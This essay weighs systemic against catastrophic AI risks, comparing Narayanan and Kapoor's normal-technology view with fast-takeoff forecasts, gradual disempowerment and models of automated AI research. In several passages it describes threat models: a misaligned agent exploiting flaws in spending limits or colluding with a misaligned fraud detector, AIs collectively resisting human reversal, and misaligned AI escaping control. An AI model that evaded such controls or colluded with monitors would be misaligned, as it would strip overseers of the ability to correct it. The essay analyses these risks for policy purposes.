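On adoption, he argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital would buy a sepsis predictor only after long meetings and an official decision, but doctors mostly started using ChatGPT without involving their institutions. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in AI as Normal Technology that such figures don't show what people use AI for. In a survey by the American Medical Association,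 most doctors used AI, but often for mundane tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys apparently measured different things, so neither settles how quickly medicine is changing.

Alexander has a better argument, which doesn't depend on doctors. The adopters that matter most in the scenario are AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories are skilled at using AI, face little regulation and already use their newest models. Slow adoption in medicine would be weak evidence of how fast they could automate their own research.

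He replies that the speed limits reflect how much data current AI needs. Self-driving cars took two decades to learn what a teenager learns in a few months of irregular practice. If AI learned from examples as efficiently as people do, it wouldn't need two decades of road tests. The comparison leaves out the teenager's roughly sixteen years of experience in seeing and moving around, but it does show that the slow progress of self-driving cars isn't a fixed limit for all future AI.

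The dispute about superintelligence is about how far AI can surpass human performance. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander replies that forecasters have repeatedly surpassed what had seemed to be the limit. Selected amateurs outdid the professional pundits of the 1980s, and teams with better statistical methods then outdid the amateurs working alone. He sees no reason why the current record should be the limit, though he concedes that forecasting may be close to its limit.

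Narayanan and Kapoor say Alexander has misunderstood them. They never claimed that biology sets the limit, and they think people will improve further by using AI. Alexander's examples partly support them, since people with better tools set most of the records he describes. But this doesn't show that people with AI will always match AI working alone. Neither side has measured how far people can improve.

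Like proponents of the normal technology view, Alexander wants control measures such as audits and monitoring, because they would give people more time while AI remains close to human level. He thinks they would fail later, and explains why by comparing ordinary computer security with espionage. A company can protect itself against most criminals because it knows its own spam filter isn't working for them, and because criminals have limited resources and remain subject to the law. A spy agency can't rely on any of that, so it has to worry about whether its own staff are loyal, and Alexander regards alignment as the equivalent of that loyalty.

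A daily spending limit and a fraud detector, the kind of safeguards Narayanan and Kapoor favor, work well against a hospital payment agent that makes mistakes. They offer much less protection if the agent can find flaws in the software that enforces the limit, or if the fraud detector is a misaligned AI system that cooperates with the agent. Keeping the detector simpler than the agent, as Narayanan and Kapoor propose, helps against collusion but may not be enough against an agent far better than any human at finding flaws.

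Alexander's fifth objection is the most relevant to the ranking. He doubts that Narayanan and Kapoor can separate speculative risks, such as misalignment, from ordinary ones, such as nuclear war. Metaculus forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too, with a quarter putting the chance of one before 2050 below 16% and another quarter putting it above 40%. Alexander also recalls that in early March 2020, some commentators considered a COVID-19 pandemic too dependent on unproven assumptions to justify alarm. He argues that deep uncertainty about a danger doesn't justify acting as if it were absent.

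He then applies the same test to systemic risks. Nobody has a precise model of how AI might erode social trust, and AI might even improve it. If misalignment is a poor basis for policy because we lack reliable probabilities for it, then so is the erosion of social trust. This is a good objection to including social trust on Narayanan and Kapoor's list of systemic harms, but it is weaker against mass surveillance, since governments already use AI to watch people. At most, then, it removes the more uncertain harms from the systemic side of the comparison.

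Alexander's last argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. Narayanan and Kapoor give no dates, so he guesses from their comparison with the Industrial Revolution that they expect the normal period to last another 50 to 100 years. He would still start preparing now, noting that people today wish earlier generations had been more careful with antibiotics and public debt. Even if superintelligence proved impossible, he would worry about machines as capable as the brightest humans, working many times faster and available in any number. He accepts that distant dangers are harder to foresee and prevent, so a long timeline would lower the priority he gives to catastrophic risks, but it wouldn't necessarily put systemic risks first.

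He also argues that the next grant should go to alignment because so few people work on it. Microsoft alone reported more than 400 people working on responsible AI in 2024, which he counts as work on bias, privacy and fairness. He estimates that companies employed roughly 125 researchers in total on alignment and existential risk. This estimate is crude, because he derived it from a 2022 projection and assumed that a quarter of such researchers worked in companies. But if it is even roughly right, someone could consider systemic harm the larger problem and still want to fund alignment first.

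### Do the two sides disagree about the same thing?

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point. In their September 2025 guide in AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that his response "mostly talks past us" because he had misidentified the points of disagreement. Alexander thinks a great deal depends on recursive self-improvement, but they don't regard it as a crux.

They also decline to describe what 2035 or 2045 will look like, though Kokotajlo's group keeps asking. They expect 2027 to look much like 2025, but say that detailed scenarios of later years are meaningful only to people who already accept the other side's worldview. They call their own view a prescription as well as a prediction, since it includes choices that people ought to make. This is a fair reason for not writing a rival to *AI 2027*, but it makes their view harder to test, because a prescription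 can't turn out to be false.

Their complaint is justified in the exchange about human biology, but less convincing on recursive self-improvement. If laboratories need long experience in the outside world to build very powerful AI, automating their research won't remove that need, and self-improvement matters little. If they can get most of the way with computers, existing data and millions of daily conversations with users, outside limits won't stop them in time. The two sides therefore disagree about how far a laboratory can get on its own, which Alexander calls a question about self-improvement and Narayanan and Kapoor call a question about bottlenecks.

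Narayanan has since moved closer to Alexander on where the danger lies. In a 2026 note about a chart from the AI company Anthropic on the automation of its research, he wrote that people can stay in control as long as they have enough points at which to oversee the process. He added that this balance "can break" under full recursive self-improvement, and that regulating such a closed loop might be more useful than regulating models by how much computing power went into them. He didn't think the chart showed that the loop was close.

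### The joint statement

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology hosted a workshop where people from both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future. They were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who attended, drafted a statement, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views. Asterisk published it that November.

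Proponents of the fast-takeoff case agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI exists. Until then, when AI takes over one task, people will probably be able to switch to another. If AI automates one part of AI research, another part becomes the bottleneck, so progress speeds up but not dramatically. AI remains mostly a tool, unable to work alone for long periods, and industries adopt it gradually as they come to trust it.

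In a footnote, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen qualify this by saying they expect AI to become less normal as it approaches strong AGI, and possibly to stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI exists. This is especially likely if a long time passes between AI that matches top humans at most jobs and AI that matches them at nearly all jobs. A government that waited for proof of strong AGI might therefore start preparing after the normal period had ended.

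Both groups also agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if someone developed and deployed it within the next decade. People displaced from one task could no longer move to another, because AI would be better than they are at learning the new one. In that case, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the normal technology view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". This leaves open whether the view would have been wrong from the start or would only have stopped being useful.

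They allow that the view might remain helpful if strong AGI arrived by a more gradual route. They don't say how gradual, and they consider the end of that route too distant to foresee or plan for. A breakthrough in 2031 would count against the view, but strong AGI in 2070 after decades of steady adoption might not. Cases in between, such as strong AGI in 2040 after fifteen years of rapid adoption, are harder to classify.

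The groups hold surprisingly similar views on safety. They agree that nobody has solved alignment, that AI systems will continue to be misaligned on the current path, and that tests will often miss it. They want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give one enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. They also oppose letting current AI systems control data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. They disagree about more capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls will help manage AI even if alignment remains unsolved. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree that these controls help with weaker systems, but expect them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. They might eventually hand important decisions to AI that developers had rigorously shown to be safe.

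Both groups consider a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI that improves AI rapidly raises capabilities and a company hides this from the public, dangerous and potentially catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor expect shortages of real-world data and other bottlenecks to prevent such an explosion, but they agree that governments should watch for one. Both groups want companies to quickly publish their latest capability trends, alignment and control methods, and safety incidents.

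Both groups think that AI may match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 but still fail at ordinary errands, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029. Record test scores therefore can't show which group is right. The signatories said they were working on measures that could.

### What the agreement means for the ranking

The two groups' priorities depend on how they expect AI to develop, and this is their main disagreement. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen can accept Narayanan and Kapoor's ranking as long as AI remains a normal technology. They still put catastrophic risks first because they think AI will more likely than not automate its own research and reach superintelligence within a decade. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on a new set of predictions, that they later shortened their forecasts.

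Even if both sides agreed on which risks should come first under each condition, a government unsure which condition applies would still have to choose. Suppose a year of work on systemic harm prevents 1 unit of harm whether or not AI stays normal, while a year of work on catastrophic risk prevents 0.2 units if AI stays normal and 10 units if it doesn't. With these invented figures, work on catastrophic risk prevents more harm on average whenever the chance that AI stops being normal exceeds about 8%, so a government that was 85% sure of the normal technology view would still put catastrophic risk first. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this calculation because they don't trust the probabilities. The two sides therefore also disagree about how to act on a possibility whose likelihood nobody can measure.

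Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their worldview would fail if strong AGI arrived within a decade, but they don't say in the joint statement that catastrophic risks would then outrank systemic ones. Their concession doesn't imply this, because their ranking covers only the case in which AI is a normal technology.

Putting catastrophe first in that case also requires showing that strong AGI is likely to escape control or help someone cause mass death. The signatories accept part of the argument for loss of control, since they expect AI systems to remain misaligned in ways that tests often miss. Only Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen add that controls outside the model would fail. If those controls held, a company or government that commanded strong AGI might gain enormous power over everyone else, and that could be the greatest danger.

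## Catastrophe without a takeoff, and systemic harm with one

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly connect slow progress with systemic harm, and Kokotajlo's group connects a fast takeoff with catastrophe. But some other writers describe how ordinary social harms could lead to catastrophe over years or decades, without any sudden advance in AI. Others point out that a takeoff could give a few people power over everyone else, even if AI did exactly what they told it. Narayanan and Kapoor already count concentrated power as a systemic harm, so a takeoff could make one of their worries more urgent.

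### Small harms that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls a risk decisive if one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing power, would wipe out humanity or cripple it for good. She calls a risk accumulative if many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this with climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total does not.

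She illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. AI agents run much of daily life. Fabricated videos have made sensible public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Because hardly anyone trusts official information, governments struggle to restore order or work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

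In this scenario, unemployment and surveillance leave civilisation unable to recover from a blackout, though they don't destroy it by themselves. So even someone who cares only about extinction would have a reason to work on systemic harm, and Kasirzadeh concludes that treating social and existential risks as separate categories is a mistake.

Narayanan and Kapoor say in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the change of focus they recommend roughly follows her distinction. But they think her account relies too much on people such as cyberattackers, whereas their concern is "simply about the current path of capitalism".

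They are right about the story, which is partly about misuse because attackers bring down the grids and small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens. But her definition doesn't require an attacker. A society in that condition might also collapse after a financial crash or a natural pandemic.

It is harder to settle whether the collapse would be permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor think that is unlikely. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, but replies that today's world is far more interconnected. Her example is COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but it is weak evidence that a shock could be irreversible, since most of the disrupted economies recovered.

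Kasirzadeh's story is also faster than the word "accumulative" suggests. Its job losses follow a rapid rollout of AI that begins in the late 2020s and leaves workers too little time to retrain. This takes little more than a decade, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take several decades. The story doesn't depend on a jump in capability, but its economic part does depend on AI spreading faster than they predict.

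### Losing influence bit by bit

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe that needs no attacker and no final shock. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because these systems needed people to function. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output goes to workers. Firms therefore have to sell things that people want and pay people to make them.

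Suppose AI becomes cheaper and better than people at one job after another. A firm that insists on human approval for its investments and purchases loses business to a rival that lets AI decide. Workers receive a shrinking share of income, so firms have less reason to make what workers want. People might still live comfortably for a long time on investments or state benefits. In the worst case, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and they can't afford even necessities.

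Governments would also need people less. A state that relies on taxes from workers has a reason to educate and listen to them. Kulveit et al. compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil, which can more easily ignore its citizens. Obedient machines also wouldn't refuse to fire on a crowd, as soldiers and police officers can. Culture would lose a similar safeguard. An ideology that ruins its followers usually dies out with them, but one that AI systems passed among themselves could survive without human followers.

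Using one institution to repair another can move the problem instead of solving it. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, it would relieve poverty, but it would also make citizens dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. This could happen without anyone intending it, even if every AI system involved did what its owner asked.

In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before AI has automated every task. Healthy employment figures for translators or radiologists therefore wouldn't rule out their theory, which also makes it hard to test. They suggest watching other measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how complex legislation becomes.

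The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano told an earlier version of this story in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is especially good at pursuing goals that people can measure. If a school authority rewards AI tutors for raising test scores, scores will rise, whether or not pupils understand more. If the same thing happens in companies, courts and ministries, society gets better at meeting targets while forgetting what the targets were for. Christiano also expected training to produce some systems that try to expand their own influence, which could eventually cause a sudden breakdown, even after a slow process.

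In a 2021 interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI employees. By then, he said, people couldn't reverse the change, because almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that opposed reversing it, and together the AIs could stop them. There might be no particular day on which people lost control.

Christiano's story describes a failure to make AI do what people intend, whereas Kulveit's group thinks people could lose influence even if they solved that problem. The difference matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that people can control AI without aligning it. Controls such as spending limits and audits might contain Christiano's misaligned systems, but they do less against gradual disempowerment, because in that case firms and governments choose to remove them.

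A gradual catastrophe could also happen soon. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity would slowly cede control to AGI and die out as a result. He put four fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040. His estimate is a personal guess, but the process he describes would take longer than the takeoff in *AI 2027* and could still be over before hospitals finished adopting AI on Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable.

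### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, through feedback loops that only make things worse. He argues that real people notice what is happening to them, disagree about it and organise. Narayanan and Kapoor give a small example of this. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new curbs on trading.

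Jedlička overstates his case a little. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries. Kulveit's group explains that resistance might fail because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, and because a country that holds back may fall behind its rivals. These are reasons to expect weak resistance, but they don't show that it would fail everywhere. Trading curbs were also easy to accept because they cost the industry little. A rule that forced firms to keep people in charge of decisions even where AI decided better would cost much more, so the Flash Crash is weaker evidence of how governments would handle it.

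Opposition might not make the change calmer. Jedlička points out that customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. In the same way, people who expect AI to take over might react so strongly that they cause a crisis. He calls such a crisis a social singularity, and it could happen before AI became especially powerful.

Another objection is that gradual disempowerment requires AI that outcompetes people in almost every role. It may not require a sudden jump in capabilities, but it does eventually require something close to strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move on to tasks that AI hasn't yet automated, and expect more and more work to consist of controlling AI. If they are right, states and firms will still need people. If AI eventually outcompetes people even at those tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor's ranking may no longer apply,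 even if AI gets there slowly.

The disagreement also affects what governments should do now. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to help AI spread, strengthen the safety net and redistribute the gains. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise finds that most work against a gradual loss of control has to happen in society, by managing how people adopt AI and making sure they can still meet their basic needs. Kulveit's group also supports taxing AI revenue, but it would restrict what AI may own and require human oversight of critical decisions too. It expects even these rules to be mostly stopgaps, because firms will try harder to avoid rules that cost them more money.

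### Slow but not normal

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by the blogger oliviahelens, accepts that they may be roughly right about the labour market of 2035. But it disputes the inference that AI must be like earlier technologies if its effects arrive gradually. A hospital might take twenty years to adopt a tool because of how hospitals work, and the tool may still be unlike anything before it. Earlier inventions helped people to think, whereas AI can do the thinking for them.

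Chess is the post's main example. After computers began to beat the best players, the former world champion Garry Kasparov argued for years that a person and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone. By about 2013, according to the post, the person had become useless. The post also cites protein shape prediction, to answer the objection that chess is a special case because it rewards fast calculation. Human methods for predicting protein shapes had stalled at about 40% accuracy, and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. This shows that people can be far from the best possible performance even in a field that doesn't depend on speed. But AlphaFold had many known protein shapes to learn from and a clear measure of success, and most management decisions offer neither.

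oliviahelens also finds it inconsistent to accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely and then to worry mainly about capitalism. It would be consistent if people with AI always kept pace with AI alone, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe. The post calls this belief true by definition, because any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in "people with AI". This criticism is a good one. A team in which the person contributes nothing still performs as well as the AI, but nobody would say that the person was in control.

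None of this decides which risks should come first, since a change can be unprecedented and still do most of its damage through inequality.

### Who would command a takeoff

People who want their country to win the race to AGI usually assume that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). On this view, AGI would do most or all work and speed up research, and the winner would turn the resulting wealth and technology into military strength. If that is right, a small group that controlled AGI could use it to rule the world. The AI wouldn't have to be misaligned, and it would be more useful to the group if it obeyed perfectly.

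Takeoff speed matters because a fast takeoff turns a short lead in time into a large lead in capability. Suppose AI capability is measured in levels, and a laboratory must be 15 levels ahead to dominate its rivals. If AI advances one level a year, a laboratory with a six-month lead is half a level ahead. If AI advances 30 levels in a year during a takeoff, the same laboratory is 15 levels ahead.

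Seizing power inside one country might take less. A would-be dictator normally needs thousands of soldiers, officials and police officers to go along, and any of them can refuse. Kulveit's group fears AI will remove this safeguard. If automation took decades, parliaments and courts could see the safeguard weakening, and there would be time to pass laws about it. After a fast takeoff, a president or the head of a company might no longer need anyone's cooperation before most people understood the danger. The result could also last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention the philosopher Will MacAskill's word "mistopia" for a world that has avoided other catastrophes but is permanently stuck with flawed values.

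They doubt that a winner would get so far ahead. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because a rival can train its own model on the leader's answers. Rivals could also steal the model, since experts generally rate the security of AI companies at only 2 or 3 on a scale where 5 would stop the most capable states. They could also sabotage or bomb a data centre. Armies would still need large numbers of drones and other weapons, which take time to produce.

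Most of these obstacles protect rival countries more than they protect citizens. A foreign government that stole the leading model could use it to defend itself, but the theft wouldn't restore a parliament's power over its own president. The best protection at home is the time it takes to build machines that could replace soldiers and police. Like Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, this one relies on slow adoption. But their essay leaves out military AI, and an army preparing for war might adopt AI much more quickly than a hospital.

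It isn't clear whether a dictatorship maintained through obedient AI is a systemic or a catastrophic harm. If catastrophe means mass death, extinction or a lasting loss of human control, the dictator hasn't caused one, because a human is still in control. But it would hardly matter to everyone else whether the dictator or the AI ruled. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call an event catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad, and they include world domination by a malevolent group.

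### The grid

| | Systemic harm | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Narayanan and Kapoor: people and firms use AI to serve their own interests. Objection: these harms may build up until they are catastrophic. | Kasirzadeh: harms weaken society until a shock destroys it. Objection: societies have often recovered. Kulveit and colleagues, Christiano: people hand over control bit by bit. Objection: they may resist in time. |
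| Fast | A small group uses obedient AI to take power. Objection: rivals may catch up, and replacing soldiers and police takes time. | *AI 2027*: misaligned AI escapes control within months. Objection: a laboratory may need years of real-world experience to build such systems. |

oliviahelens belongs in the slow row but in neither column, since the post's main argument is about how unusual AI is. Knowing the speed of progress only tells a reader which row to look at. In the slow row, the choice of column depends on whether societies can repair the damage and whether institutions go on needing people. In the fast row it depends on whether the AI obeys and, if it does, on who gives the orders.

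A government that doesn't know which row of the grid it is in can still try to prevent extreme concentrations of wealth and power. This would help against both kinds of systemic harm and would slow some of the processes that lead to a gradual catastrophe. It might not help in the scenario in *AI 2027*, and could make things worse if it led to more competitors racing each other. Kasirzadeh would combine central oversight of the most advanced systems, loosely modelled on nuclear nonproliferation, with many separate bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do. This covers more of the grid than either approach alone, but the central body would itself hold a lot of power.

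### Dangers that outlast the arrival of AGI

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks: takeover by misaligned AGI, deliberate misuse of obedient AGI, a war to stop a rival from getting AGI, Kasirzadeh's accumulating collapse, and the gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each follow instructions. These risks rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. The reason for rejecting one may even make another more likely. For example, if AGI is easy to align, takeover is less likely, but a tyrant has less to fear from using it.

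Suppose each of the five has a 5% chance of happening. The chance of at least one is about 23% if they are statistically independent, 5% if they can only happen together, and 25% if each rules out the others. These numbers are invented, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say that nobody can supply real ones. But the example shows that several modest risks can add up to a large one, and that the total depends heavily on how they are connected.

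Solving alignment would remove only takeover by misaligned AGI from the list, though aligned AI might help people deal with the other four. The dangers could also come long after AGI. The first AGI might be safe and a more powerful successor might not, or governments might prevent misuse for twenty years and then fail. So if someone built strong AGI in 2031 and nothing terrible had happened by 2035, it would be too early to conclude that systemic harms deserved priority. But if a danger came twenty years after AGI, people would have had twenty years to learn how to control it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to learn a lot about control by practising it.

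Faster progress would shrink that time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if a race makes AI development twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before a stronger one replaces it. Legislation and public debate can't simply speed up to match. A race would also worsen the dangers in the slow row of the grid, because these need political solutions more than technical ones.

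Some catastrophes don't require AGI. Nuclear deterrence relies on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that AI could undermine this by locating hidden submarines, by guiding drones that disable command centres, or by leaving commanders less time to check whether an alarm is real. They concede that AI advice might also make military decisions more reliable. But a government might be quicker to launch its missiles if it believed, even wrongly, that an enemy could find them.

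The preventive war they fear also doesn't require a fast takeoff. A government might attack a rival's data centres because it believed the rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, so a mistaken forecast of a fast takeoff could cause a catastrophe even if AI was advancing slowly.

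## Whether automated AI research would produce a jump in capability

Narayanan and Kapoor expect limits outside the laboratory to hold even if AI improves itself, but they concede that self-improvement might prove them wrong. The ranking therefore depends in part on whether AI progress would speed up sharply once AI systems took over the research.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fizzles

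In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) assume that AI systems do every task in AI research and that the number of computer chips stays fixed. Any further progress must then come from software, which here means a model's design, its training method and data, and the tools developers build around it.

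Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles and the chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, however, the two researchers finish in six weeks, and progress speeds up. Progress speeds up only if the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers each doubling takes.

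The number r is how many times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the work ever put into improving the software. Software has doubled when the same chips produce as much research as twice the number of AI researchers would have produced before, whether because each researcher needs less computing power or because each is more capable.

If A is the level of software and E is cumulative effort, then A = E^r in suitable units. AI researchers supply all the effort, so E grows at a rate proportional to A. For A to double, E has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, but a workforce twice as large does it, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. Each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last if r is 1.2, and about 35% more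 if r is 0.7.

The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes 30 days.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings (32-fold) | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 296 days | 4.4 years |
| 1 | The same | 150 days | 300 days |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 121 days | 188 days |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 73 days | 80 days |

With r at 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in 275 days, which is impossible in a real system. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall below 1 eventually, because there is a limit to what a fixed number of chips can do. But they see no good reason to think the limit lies just above human ability.

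A fizzle might not feel slow at first. With r at 0.7, software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson say this is roughly how much leading AI systems were improving each year when they wrote, including the gains from more and better chips. But the systems improving at this pace in a fizzle would already be able to do AI research.

Progress in the model is smooth, with no jump in the strict sense, but outsiders see only what a company releases. If r were 1.2 and a company released a system every three months, the public would see software improve about 11-fold in the first three months and about 55-fold in the next three, which would look like a jump to most people.

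### How large r might be

Nobody can yet measure r for AI systems doing research, so Eth and Davidson estimate it from human research. For image recognition, the research group Epoch AI compared growth in the number of people publishing papers with the fall in the computing power needed to reach a given standard. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, ranging from 0.8 to 2.4. It also estimated 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, a common method of optimisation, and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Those three fields are weaker evidence because they mostly don't use the neural networks behind current AI.

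Eth and Davidson then adjust the figure twice. They raise it to between 1 and 4, because efficiency statistics leave out new abilities and improvements that developers make after the main training run. Then they cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year and the AI researchers in their scenario would not. At 0.5, each doubling would take twice as long as the last, and at 2 it would take 29% less time. Their range therefore includes both progress that soon slows and an explosion, and the adjustments are largely guesswork. They put the chance of an explosion under these conditions at 30% to 60%, and hesitated to publish a number.

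They also think an explosion is more likely if automation comes early, because researchers will have used up fewer of the easy improvements by then. This agrees with Lifland's view that short timelines and fast takeoff go together.

### What might hold it back

The most obvious limit on automated AI research is computing power, which researchers need to run experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If millions of automated researchers shared a fixed number of chips, many might spend their time waiting for results.

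Better algorithms may also need bigger computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that found efficiency improving about 2.5-fold a year in the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold in small ones. They describe an extreme case in which capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A from 100 to a million adds nothing. They accept, though, that the study's result may have another explanation, which is that researchers found algorithms that suit large runs because those were the runs they were trying to improve.

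Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. Automated researchers could also check each experiment for mistakes before running it. These arguments sound plausible, but two other economists got inconclusive results when they tried to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experimental computing power.

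Training also takes time. If every round of improvement needed a training run of several months, the loop could repeat only a few times a year, however high r was. Eth and Davidson expect developers to spend part of each efficiency gain on shorter runs. If the first run took two months and each later run took three quarters as long as the one before, the runs would take at most eight months in total, however many there were. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

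Their model begins with full automation, so it leaves out the tasks that remain with people. If AI did 80% of research work instantly and people did the other 20% at their usual pace, research would go only five times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it. As its model Claude wrote more code, human reviewers became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

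Progress can also stall because AI is good at improving only some parts of a system. In an example from Cunningham's group, running a model involves two processes. If both use the same amount of compute and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient, total compute falls by only about half. Efficiency grows quickly until the process that AI can't improve accounts for almost all the remaining compute. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, and an observer in the middle of one might easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

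### The need for outside feedback

Narayanan and Kapoor put most weight on feedback from the world, and the research literature gives them some support. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found that AI systems improve themselves best when something reliable, such as a proof checker or software tests, can check their answers. Without such a check, systems tend to confirm their own mistakes, and models trained on their own output can lose quality and variety. The survey covers only published work, so it may miss the most advanced efforts inside companies.

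A shortage of feedback wouldn't slow everything equally. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms and so speed up further AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. AI might therefore get better very quickly at coding, mathematics and training other AI systems while improving slowly at law or hospital management. Progress could still spread to every field if, for instance, a narrow system discovered how to learn a new job from very few examples.

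Narayanan and Kapoor's economic forecast would still hold after a narrow acceleration, because firms would lack AI that could do most of their work. Their safety argument would be harder to defend. An attacker can easily check whether a piece of code breaks into a computer, so hacking is much more like the narrow capabilities than medicine is. A narrow acceleration is less likely to enable biological attacks, because they are harder to test without a laboratory.

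### What AI systems were doing in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its own AI research Claude does, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "collaborates" if it does large parts of a task under close human direction, and "leads" if it does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. Claude collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work and did none of it with full autonomy.

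To build this index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude studied how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic therefore relied on its own models to judge how important those models were. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees, which might let them check the figures.

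Even if the index is accurate, it doesn't measure the speed of research. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did those tasks instantly and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect might be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to supervise and correct it. The rise from February to August is more striking than the level, but it covers only six months at one company.

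OpenAI made a similar claim the same month. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built its "automated research intern", a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people still had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully.

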